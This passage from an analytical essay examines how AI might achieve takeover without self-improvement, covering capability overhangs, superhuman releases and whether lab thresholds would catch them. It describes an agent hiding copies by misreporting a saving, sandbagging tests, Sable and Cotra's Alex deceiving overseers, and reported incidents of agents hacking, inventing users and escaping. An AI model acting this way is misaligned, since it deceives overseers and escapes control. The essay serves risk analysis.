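| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
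| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual limits were already generous, but on HealthBench even more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra thinking helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit.

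Some of the larger gains also depended partly on feedback from the researchers. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 without this feedback. Even then, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of a model's answers was correct, whereas someone relying on the model would need to know which one. The FrontierMath result rests on just 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

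This suggests that the overhang is uneven across the skills useful for takeover. Longer thinking should help a lot with hacking, because a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked. I expect smaller gains in winning someone's trust or judging how a government will react, because feedback is slower and less reliable, though none of these benchmarks tests this.

### What longer thinking means for regulation

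Several laws identify potentially dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Ord argues that longer thinking weakens such rules. He cites an estimate that running a model with ten times the computing power can improve it as much as training it with three to ten times the computing power. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much computing power to think. The example holds if each tenfold increase in thinking is equivalent to about a 5.6-fold increase in training. The model would be below both legal thresholds but perform like one well above them.

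Few people could afford that for everyday work, but they could for a handful of important tasks. A bigger limitation is that performance often levels off after the first few tenfold increases, and getting past the plateau takes further research. The plateau may be moving to larger budgets, though. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau within the budgets it tried on two simulated networks. McFadyen and colleagues tested five newer models on one of those networks with up to 100 million tokens and found that two leveled off, one of them after completing most of the attack.

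Longer thinking is also reassuring in one way, because it limits how many copies can run at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power to reach some level of ability, the chips that ran 100,000 copies can run only 1,000. Ord points out that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Governments and safety researchers could then study them before they became common.

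This respite would last only until the cost fell. Two tenfold cost reductions would bring the number of copies back to 100,000, each with the ability that only 1,000 had before. An expensive demonstration is therefore a useful warning if people take it to mean that the same ability will soon be cheap.

### Abilities that only the company has seen

Companies can also let a model think at length during training, train a new version to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and within three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method will work as well for language models. He says it is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, so it falls outside the routes considered here.

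Ord notes that the EU's rules require oversight of a powerful model only once it is on the market, so a company could make its best system much more capable without outsiders knowing. This secrecy matters however the company improves its models. There have already been gaps between internal and public models, as with Anthropic's Model 2 and the research model behind most of the July attack.

Hiding a model is dangerous because it gives everyone else less time to prepare and makes steady progress inside the company look like a sudden jump when the company releases something. It does not make the model more capable. Ord proposes that companies be required to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term. This would not help with abilities the company itself has overlooked.

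### How much is left to draw out

*Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, contains a good objection to this idea. Less capable systems can also use cheap chips and all the text on the internet, so developers should already have exhausted these resources by the time they build a human-level AI, and each can be used up only once. One participant replied that earlier systems might be unable to use some resource at all, but conceded that one would then have to explain why the ability to use it appears so suddenly.

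The objection has held up well for text and for idle chips. Models read much of the internet during training, and companies that compete for expensive chips have little reason to leave them unused. This removes most of the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. But developers could still find ways to run a model with less computation, which would let chips already in use do more work. A company can also move chips from training to running copies whenever it likes.

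Another objection is that ability tends to improve gradually. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so a tester who tries several budgets can roughly predict the success rate at the next one. But ability can still jump suddenly, because anyone with access to the model can go from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million by changing a setting and spending a few more dollars per task.

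Companies also use up overhangs in ordinary product work, because they want to sell any better way they find to use their models. Some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, are so simple that there may be little left to improve. But new models keep creating new overhangs. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from their techniques than smaller ones, and AISI found that newer models gain more from large computing budgets than older ones. The gap between how a model performs on a test that uses little computing power and what it can do at full ability may therefore be widening, even as developers adopt individual techniques.

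An overhang worth about a year of progress is realistic on tasks that are easy to check, because AISI has measured one. I know of no comparable evidence that an overhang could take a model from harmless to capable of takeover. An overhang looks most dangerous when a model is already close to that capability, and when its developer has relied on a narrow safety margin.

### When the AI benefits instead of its developer

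The developer normally decides how many copies of a system to run, which tools they have and how long they may think, so the developer gains from an overhang. A misaligned system benefits if it finds the unused resource first or can use it without permission.

Suppose an AI agent that works on the company's software discovers the tenfold saving from the earlier example but reports it as threefold. The company expects its chips to run 300,000 copies, but they could run a million. The other 700,000 could run without the company knowing, because every chip would look as busy as it expects. This is technically AI improving AI, but it needs to happen only once, and the copies don't have to become more capable. The agent would still have to fool any engineer who measured the new software independently, and the hidden copies would have to keep their work out of the records. OpenAI already tests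 its models on writing efficient software for AI chips.

A system outside the company could draw on resources that its developer can't legally use. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post on a talk by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, reports his warning that the first AI will find "an Internet worth of computers to take over". Experts who commented on Palisade's experiment pointed out that most of those computers are poorly suited to running today's largest models. More efficient ways of running a model would gradually make more of them useful.

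Unmeasured ability is also dangerous when people have already decided how much to trust a system. If a company tests a model with little computing power and then gives it broad access and days to work, the safeguards may be too weak for what the model can now do. A misaligned model could concentrate its effort on the one or two steps of a plan that need the most, such as getting past a particular monitor. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests creates an overhang that its developers don't know about.

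The developer can use the same savings in computing power for defence. If each copy needed a tenth as much computing power, a company that kept running 100,000 copies would free nine tenths of its chips. That would be enough to check the copies' work far more thoroughly, but the company would give up the revenue from running 900,000 more copies.

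## Release of a system that is already superhuman

In a superhuman release, a new model is already capable enough to be dangerous when the company starts using it, whereas mass copying and capability overhangs both begin with a model that people already have.

The leading companies now use AI throughout the development of new models, so a superhuman system developed without AI help is becoming unlikely. But that help may only make the system arrive sooner. With the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, a model that takes a year to develop would otherwise have taken about 20 months, and it would have been just as dangerous when it arrived.

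### Sable, a model that leaps ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic uses a new training method to produce Sable, a model that remembers what it learns and reasons mostly in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Sable also performs better when it runs on more chips, as though 200,000 brains shared their memories.

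AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects the relevant passages from the book. Galvanic sets Sable to work on mathematical problems for 16 hours, at 100 vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹² vectors

If each vector counted as one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think through a trillion vectors. During the run, Sable develops ways of thinking so different from those of earlier models that a safeguard Galvanic had tested on those models fails to raise an alarm.

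Self-improvement plays a part in what follows. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so while solving the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants future versions to have more often. Its copies later break into Galvanic, where the company is deriving a smaller model from Sable, and replace that model's weights with ones Sable has chosen. Sable also builds versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields, including one for biomedicine, and cripples them in other ways so that they follow orders.

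None of these steps is a cycle in which each version builds a better successor. Sable makes its first large gain through Galvanic's training method and 16 hours of thinking, before anyone changes its weights again. Some critics of the book call this rapid self-improvement, which is fair if the term includes learning to think better. If the term covers only AIs building better successors, the story starts as the release of a superhuman system combined with an overhang, and the AI does AI research later.

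The video series AI in Context, presented in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, retold the book's story with a system closer to today's. In this version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The producers wanted to show that a takeover might not require a breakthrough in how AI works. But their Sable also fine-tunes its own weights, so their version needs less new technology and more direct self-modification than the book's.

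*More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises. The most important one here is Sable's overnight jump in ability. If Sable's abilities had grown over a dozen models, Galvanic would probably have seen some clumsy escape attempts and learned from them. Defenders of the book reply that a smooth trend is made of many small jumps, and that Sable's new method is no stranger than the invention of step-by-step reasoning was. That makes a jump plausible, but the first models to reason step by step were nowhere near able to take over. Sable's jump would have to be far larger, or come when models were already close to being able to take over.

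### A new kind of AI that needs little research

Steven Byrnes, a physicist now working on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks such a leap is likely, though not from language models. According to *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, and fears systems that learn the way brains do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he partly defends an older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

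He argues that language models become useful long before they match the best people because they learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. A brain-like system would instead have to work things out for itself. Most of the effort would go into getting it to do anything impressive, and by then its design would be almost complete.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months. By Byrnes's account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He also expects the new kind of system to need far less computing power to train than language models, which makes him pessimistic about any effort to delay or govern it.

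Byrnes thinks the gap is small because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core. Billions of people share essentially one brain design, and each can learn engineering or medicine without anyone redesigning the brain. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in the vast neuroscience literature.

But a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. Someone could explain the core of a language model in 30 pages, yet engineers needed years to make language models good. Early versions of a brain-like system would probably waste computing power, so the companies with the most chips would get useful results first. They might also combine the new method with language models, which would spread the gain over several releases. Byrnes doubts this combination would help much.

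Another objection is that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful. But researchers copying a finished design may not get useful results at every step. If they copied a steam engine piece by piece, it might not move until they added the last one.

Nobody has built such a system, so the argument rests on analogies. It also depends on language models levelling off, which they have shown little sign of doing so far. This is still the clearest case of a route without self-improvement, because people would do the last of the research themselves.

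### A model trained on human approval

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a scenario that needs no new method. A company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific work on a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it practises a huge variety of tasks for rewards, many of which depend on whether human evaluators approve of the result.

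The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Alex understands how Magma trains it, and it learns to look honest while deceiving when that earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma penalises every lie it catches, but this also rewards Alex for telling lies that nobody catches. Alex eventually passes every safety test that Magma can devise.

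Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to do research, and they change the world so quickly that people can't follow the details. Pleasing the evaluators was Alex's best strategy while people were in control, but once they aren't, it can do better by seizing control of its own rewards or of whatever else it wants. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may just become more patient.

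AI research plays a smaller part in this scenario than it may seem to. Cotra assumes that Alex can already do frontier science when Magma deploys it, and that enough copies of it could defeat humanity. The copies work on chip design, biotechnology, robotics and other fields as well as machine learning, and rapid progress in those other fields could weaken people's control in the same way. But the argument still depends on automated research of some kind and on running many copies. Alex also keeps improving, because Magma continues to train it on the work it does after deployment.

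Cotra concluded that takeover would be more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this kind of training was enough to produce a model like Alex, and companies took only the most obvious precautions. She didn't claim that all three assumptions were true, and she considered the exact story very unlikely. She mainly expected slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear line between deploying one model and training the next.

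Companies now go beyond the obvious precautions by reading models' reasoning and testing whether models can sabotage research, so her conclusion does not apply directly. Other parts of the story resemble how real AI systems have behaved. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a scorer when they attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests.

### Whether weaker systems would come first

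In each of these accounts, people go from a model they can control to one they can't control, and they don't learn enough in between. Paul Christiano has long doubted this would happen. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training Alex goes through, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

In a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. Because many people want powerful AI, he expected someone to build the slightly worse version first, and that version to transform the world before the better one exists. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even in his slow takeoff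 the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

People who expect sudden progress often cite human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have achieved vastly more. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once other changes made it possible. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, and they sell the mediocre ones too.

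In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that a slightly weaker system could exist first and still not matter. It might not impress anyone enough to act, or it might exist for only a few weeks or only inside one company.

Events since then mostly favour Christiano. Weaker systems came first and attracted enormous investment and more than a billion users. But his forecasts now fit his definition poorly. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, so if superintelligence arrived that soon and the economy then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. AI ability could improve continuously inside the companies while the rest of the world experienced a sudden change.

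Experts also disagree less than they used to about whether such a change could come soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but 20% is still a high probability for something so drastic.

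### How large the jumps have been

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in nearly 40 historical technology trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the previous rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 3,000 times its own weight. Leaps are probably rarer than these results suggest, because the group looked partly at trends where people already suspected a leap.

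The bomb was also less sudden for the people who built it than for most of the world, which learned of it in August 1945. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. The first reactor started up in Chicago four years later, and the first bomb test followed two and a half years after that.

AlphaGo Zero's training is a similar case in AI. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best, while its total training grew less than threefold. Earlier Go programs had taken many years to cross the same range. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. If the skills needed for takeover behaved like Go, a model would cross that range in five or six months of ordinary progress.

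AI probably improves more slowly at most skills than at Go, where a program gets perfect feedback. Among a million players, the distance from the thousandth-best to slightly above the best is roughly two standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one standard deviation of skill, crossing the same distance in another skill takes a hundredfold increase, or about two years at ninefold growth per year. That would leave time for several intermediate models, which could serve as warnings if the company tested them and paid attention to the results.

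General capability indexes have so far shown faster progress rather than a single leap. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a model released three months after its predecessor brings six months of progress at the old rate. The largest recent step was probably Claude Mythos Preview, which Forecasting AI Futures described as over eight months of progress in two months. A step of that size is a big surprise for anyone planning safeguards, but it is much smaller than the leap in Byrnes's scenario.

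A single skill can improve faster than an index that averages many skills. In Palisade's replication experiment, the success rate of Anthropic's best model rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back on the book's first year, write that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in Mythos. Mythos is the best recent example of how a superhuman release might begin, because Anthropic found the dangerous skill after it had trained the model.

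Some apparent jumps in capability come from how people measure it. A model that improves steadily can quickly go from failing most of a set of similar tasks to passing most of them. OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings went from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for Astra, but the scale has only two levels above the ordinary, so even a modest improvement can change the rating.

### Christiano's warning

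Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover as he defines it (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%.

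Christiano's explanation of why AI systems would do this resembles Cotra's. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, argued that training rewards a model for scoring highly rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier that year, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code and hacked a maintainer's email.

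Christiano's near-term forecast relies heavily on research automation, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main worry for the very short term is that AI development is increasingly automated. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence for takeover without self-improvement. The problem with training is more general, because a model can learn to game its grading whether people or other AI systems designed the grading.

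Mowshowitz also says that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, which suggests that Christiano still expects gradual progress. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the past few months had looked roughly as one would expect shortly before something really bad happened. The warning he predicted has appeared in weaker systems, but he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to act on it.

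### Release begins inside the company

A model can affect the world as soon as its developer lets it use tools, so release includes internal use as well as a public launch. Developers usually give their own agents access to source code, passwords and large numbers of chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that such agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised deployment on the company's servers, for example by planting malware in its development systems.

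OpenAI has already had a mild version of this. It never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, and later that month its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Cotra's story assumed that Magma could keep Alex off the internet until deployment, but OpenAI's agents got out during training and testing.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a takeover scenario from Christiano in which a swarm of internal agents gains effective control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the government. Christiano's scenario begins with an intelligence explosion, but the later steps would work just as well for a model that people had made superhuman through ordinary training.

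A company may also be unable to keep such a model to itself. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. A thief could use those methods to train a similar model without the original developer's precautions. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

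Internal use also grows for safety reasons. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all plan to rely more on AI systems for their safety work. Having people check everything those systems produce slows the work, but checking less may give the systems the power to take over.

### The skills a takeover needs

Hacking is probably the furthest along of these skills. It could give a system money, chips, a hiding place and access to the records that might expose it. It is also easy to practise in training because the feedback is clear.

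Persuasion matters because people can still switch machines off. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's argument that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. The agent that invented a user to support its own request did this on a tiny scale. But deceiving the maintainers of one piece of software is far from splitting a government, which a system can't safely rehearse.

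Long-term planning connects the other skills. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview was for technical tasks with clear results, whereas a takeover might require months of work against people who change their plans. A system with ordinary persuasive ability and excellent planning could perhaps wait for a crisis that makes people careless. If it thought faster than its opponents, it would have more time to prepare.

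Weapons research would let a system threaten or kill people, as Sable does when its specialist biomedical model helps it cause a pandemic. Such work usually requires physical experiments, so a system confined to computers would need laboratories and people willing to follow its instructions. Christiano told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it.

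AI research requires some of the same abilities as a takeover, above all programming and planning. But an AI can be good at research without being able to manipulate people or make a pathogen, and it can be good at hacking without knowing which training method to try next. Either set of skills can therefore develop first. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and below High for self-improvement.

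## Which routes the research thresholds would catch, and what other triggers exist

OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6 Astra count against relying on research thresholds to warn of a takeover, because the model's hacking ability came before its research ability. But there is a good case for these thresholds even if AI never improves itself.

### Research ability as a stand-in for general danger

A system able to take over could probably also do AI research, since both would require writing software, planning months ahead, recovering from failures and working without supervision. The three leading companies each have a threshold for what a model could do in research. Anthropic's is a model that could replace all the research staff, OpenAI's is one that could outperform human research scientists, and Google's is one that could do any capabilities team's job. A company that found this ability in testing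 would have to respond even if it never used the model for its own research.

Google DeepMind calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could lead to severe harm in several ways, including misalignment and misuse. Anthropic tests AI research before other fields partly because rapid progress there could bring on every other danger in its policy. Both reasons mainly concern the dangers of faster progress. Research thresholds can warn of takeover in general only if AI doesn't gain the skills for a takeover before the skills for research.

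There is some reason to believe this. Companies train their models hard on programming and research, but no company sets out to train a model to overthrow a government. Research ability is also easier to measure, because a company can compare a model with its own researchers, whereas nobody can safely rehearse a takeover.

The companies have set their research thresholds so high that an AI might be able to take over without reaching them. Models did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, yet OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. If enough competent copies could steal money, chips and access, they might not need the judgement it takes to choose a research direction. But people would fight back, and outwitting them for months could take at least as much judgement as good research does. No AI has tried to take over this way, so there is little evidence either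 way.

The evidence on hacking is clearer. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on September 1 and its first High rating for self-improvement eleven weeks later. Hacking alone is not enough for a takeover. OpenAI responded because it tracks hacking separately from self-improvement. So far, the other thresholds have caught what the research threshold missed.

They cover other skills less well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory and says the company expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. Google has thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, but they concern people who misuse a model, and they require safeguards on its use only before external release. If Google kept a model that was superb at hacking or manipulation for internal use, these thresholds would require Google to protect the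 weights but not to restrict what the model did.

### When progress is steady, or people speed it up

Tests of acceleration are a weaker proxy, because a dangerous system can arrive without any acceleration. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and a system capable of takeover needs 729 times as much as today's best model. Since 729 is 9³, the system arrives in three years. Progress is no faster in the last year than in the first, so it never meets Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier pace or OpenAI's threshold of five times.

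Progress can also speed up for reasons the tests exclude. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. People developed those methods. Another such advance could bring a dangerous model much closer, but Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, and Google counts only acceleration that results from using a model. These exclusions make sense if the worry is AI speeding up its own development, but less so if it is the release of a superhuman model, which would be equally dangerous whether people or AI came up with the methods behind it.

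The brain-like system that Byrnes fears would be even harder to catch, because no capability index would show the jump until the system existed. The small team that built it might also work for a company without a safety framework.

### Copies, costs and timing

None of the research thresholds becomes stricter as the number of copies grows. Anthropic's replacement test does involve numbers, since models would have to be able to do the work of the whole research staff, but that takes only enough copies to fill a department. If the department had 3,000 people, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be 100,000 times as many.

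The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario could each do nearly any intellectual work, so they would pass a test of research ability. A large number of less capable copies might not pass. OpenAI had reported a self-improvement rating for only one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that rating was below High. METR thinks the agents in the attack still achieved things together that no single agent could have.

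Crossing a threshold doesn't limit the number of copies either. OpenAI must halt development at its Critical level, but that would not by itself stop copies of earlier models. Google comes closest to counting copies. It sets no maximum, but it considers the scale of deployment when judging whether its safeguards are adequate, reasoning that small, private deployments may be much less risky than large or public ones.

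The research thresholds are better at catching one kind of overhang, because Anthropic and Google both consider cost. Models that could do the research staff's work at ten times the cost would not meet either company's threshold. If engineers cut the cost of running them to a tenth, the same models would meet both thresholds without any new training. But someone would have to reassess the models after the cost fell, and Google's rule for reassessment concerns new versions with greater abilities, so a cheaper way to run an old version might not prompt a new assessment.

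Whether the thresholds catch abilities that appear only with better tools or longer thinking depends on how well the company tests. Google tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power during tests. OpenAI's governance framework treats the abilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. These rules are sensible, but the margin has to be large, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best models could complete hacking tasks seven times as long when given 20 times as many tokens.

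For a superhuman release, the timing of tests matters most, because a test helps only if the company runs it before giving the model tools and access. Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable makes its leap in 16 hours, so an analysis published within 30 days could come too late.

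| Research threshold | Warning of very many copies? | Warning of unused ability? | Warning of a superhuman release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace all research staff | If the copies are good enough researchers | If tests draw it out, or if running costs fall | Yes, unless other dangerous skills come first |
| Anthropic: progress at double the normal rate | Only if the copies speed up AI research | Only as part of a speed-up that automation causes | Not if progress is steady or people speed it up |
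| OpenAI, High: an engineer's help for every researcher | Probably, though GPT-5.6 Sol was below it in July | If tests draw it out | Probably, though Astra's hacking ability came first |
| OpenAI, Critical: a superhuman research agent | Only if a copy outdoes human researchers | If tests draw it out | Yes, unless other dangerous skills come first |
| OpenAI, Critical: five times the 2024 pace | Only if progress becomes five times as fast | Very unlikely | Only after several months of very rapid progress |
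| Google: substantial acceleration | Only if the copies speed up AI research | Only after people have used it to speed up research | Not if progress is steady or people speed it up |
| Google: models could do any capabilities team's work | If the copies are good enough researchers | If tests draw it out, or if running costs fall | Yes, unless other dangerous skills come first |

### Triggers based on access, stealth and general ability

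Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. The systems must also be plausibly capable of irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety. It might later apply in governments too.

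This threshold is better suited to catching mass copying than any of the research thresholds, because it depends on how much people have entrusted to AI systems, which usually grows with the number of copies at work. A model could also reach it with only moderate ability, without being an exceptional researcher. It might not cover copies that quietly gathered money and servers while doing ordinary commercial work, because such work is not a high-stakes setting and gathering resources is not obviously sabotage.

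In response, Anthropic promises only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also recommends that every developer be able to make a strong case that its systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. The case can be simple while models are too weak to do much harm. As they improve, it would probably need evidence that they either couldn't commit sabotage unnoticed or have no tendency to, along with code review and limits on their access.

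Google DeepMind has an alternative trigger, its Stealth and Situational Awareness level. A model reaches it if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at research could qualify. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including from internal use, and, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

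A model stealthy enough to reach this level might also hide its ability from the test. Google may accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, but that is hardest to judge in a model that hides them well. Many copies acting together may not need much stealth. OpenAI's agents, for example, planned their attack on a message board that nobody was watching.

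The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) has tiers for "loss of control" that describe a model's general ability as well as its stealth. OpenAI published the framework on May 28 to explain how the company complies with new laws. A tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations set up to make it do so. A tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought. A tier 3 model is better than the best people at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it has escaped human control.

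GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have some of the abilities that tier 2 describes, since it evaded monitors better than its predecessor in some tests, but tier 2's "reliably" is a much stronger condition. Tier 3 would catch a superhuman system of the kind Good imagined, but it might miss one that was superhuman only at hacking and deception, because tier 3 also requires a model to excel at most complex projects. One of OpenAI's examples for tier 3 is a model that acquires resources and expands its capacity while people try to stop it. This is close to the replication thresholds the companies abandoned.

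OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The framework mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the danger is that they might get around oversight.

### What California and the European Union require

OpenAI's governance framework, written to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice, defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model that evades its developer's control, or acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It counts harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. These definitions apply whether or not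 the AI had improved itself, and any of the three routes could cause harm on that scale long before a takeover.

The duties mostly concern assessment and disclosure. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state could therefore learn of a dangerous model that the public had never seen. The European code goes further, because its signatories agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but each company defines its own risk tiers and what counts as acceptable.

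California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often far less. The law also counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so his figures may not settle which models it covers. But they suggest that a model could be among the best in the world and still fall below the threshold. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations should catch more such models. Neither threshold counts the computing power used to run copies of a model.

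### A limit on how well models predict text

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI becomes, regardless of how it gains those capabilities. Pachocki began on November 22 with an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. He also wants developers to share testing methods and check one another's safety claims.

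The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each new piece of text, a model gives every possible continuation a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the one that actually followed, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four options. Better predictions lower both perplexity and loss. OpenAI's published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These are evidently losses, because perplexity in the strict sense cannot be less than 1.

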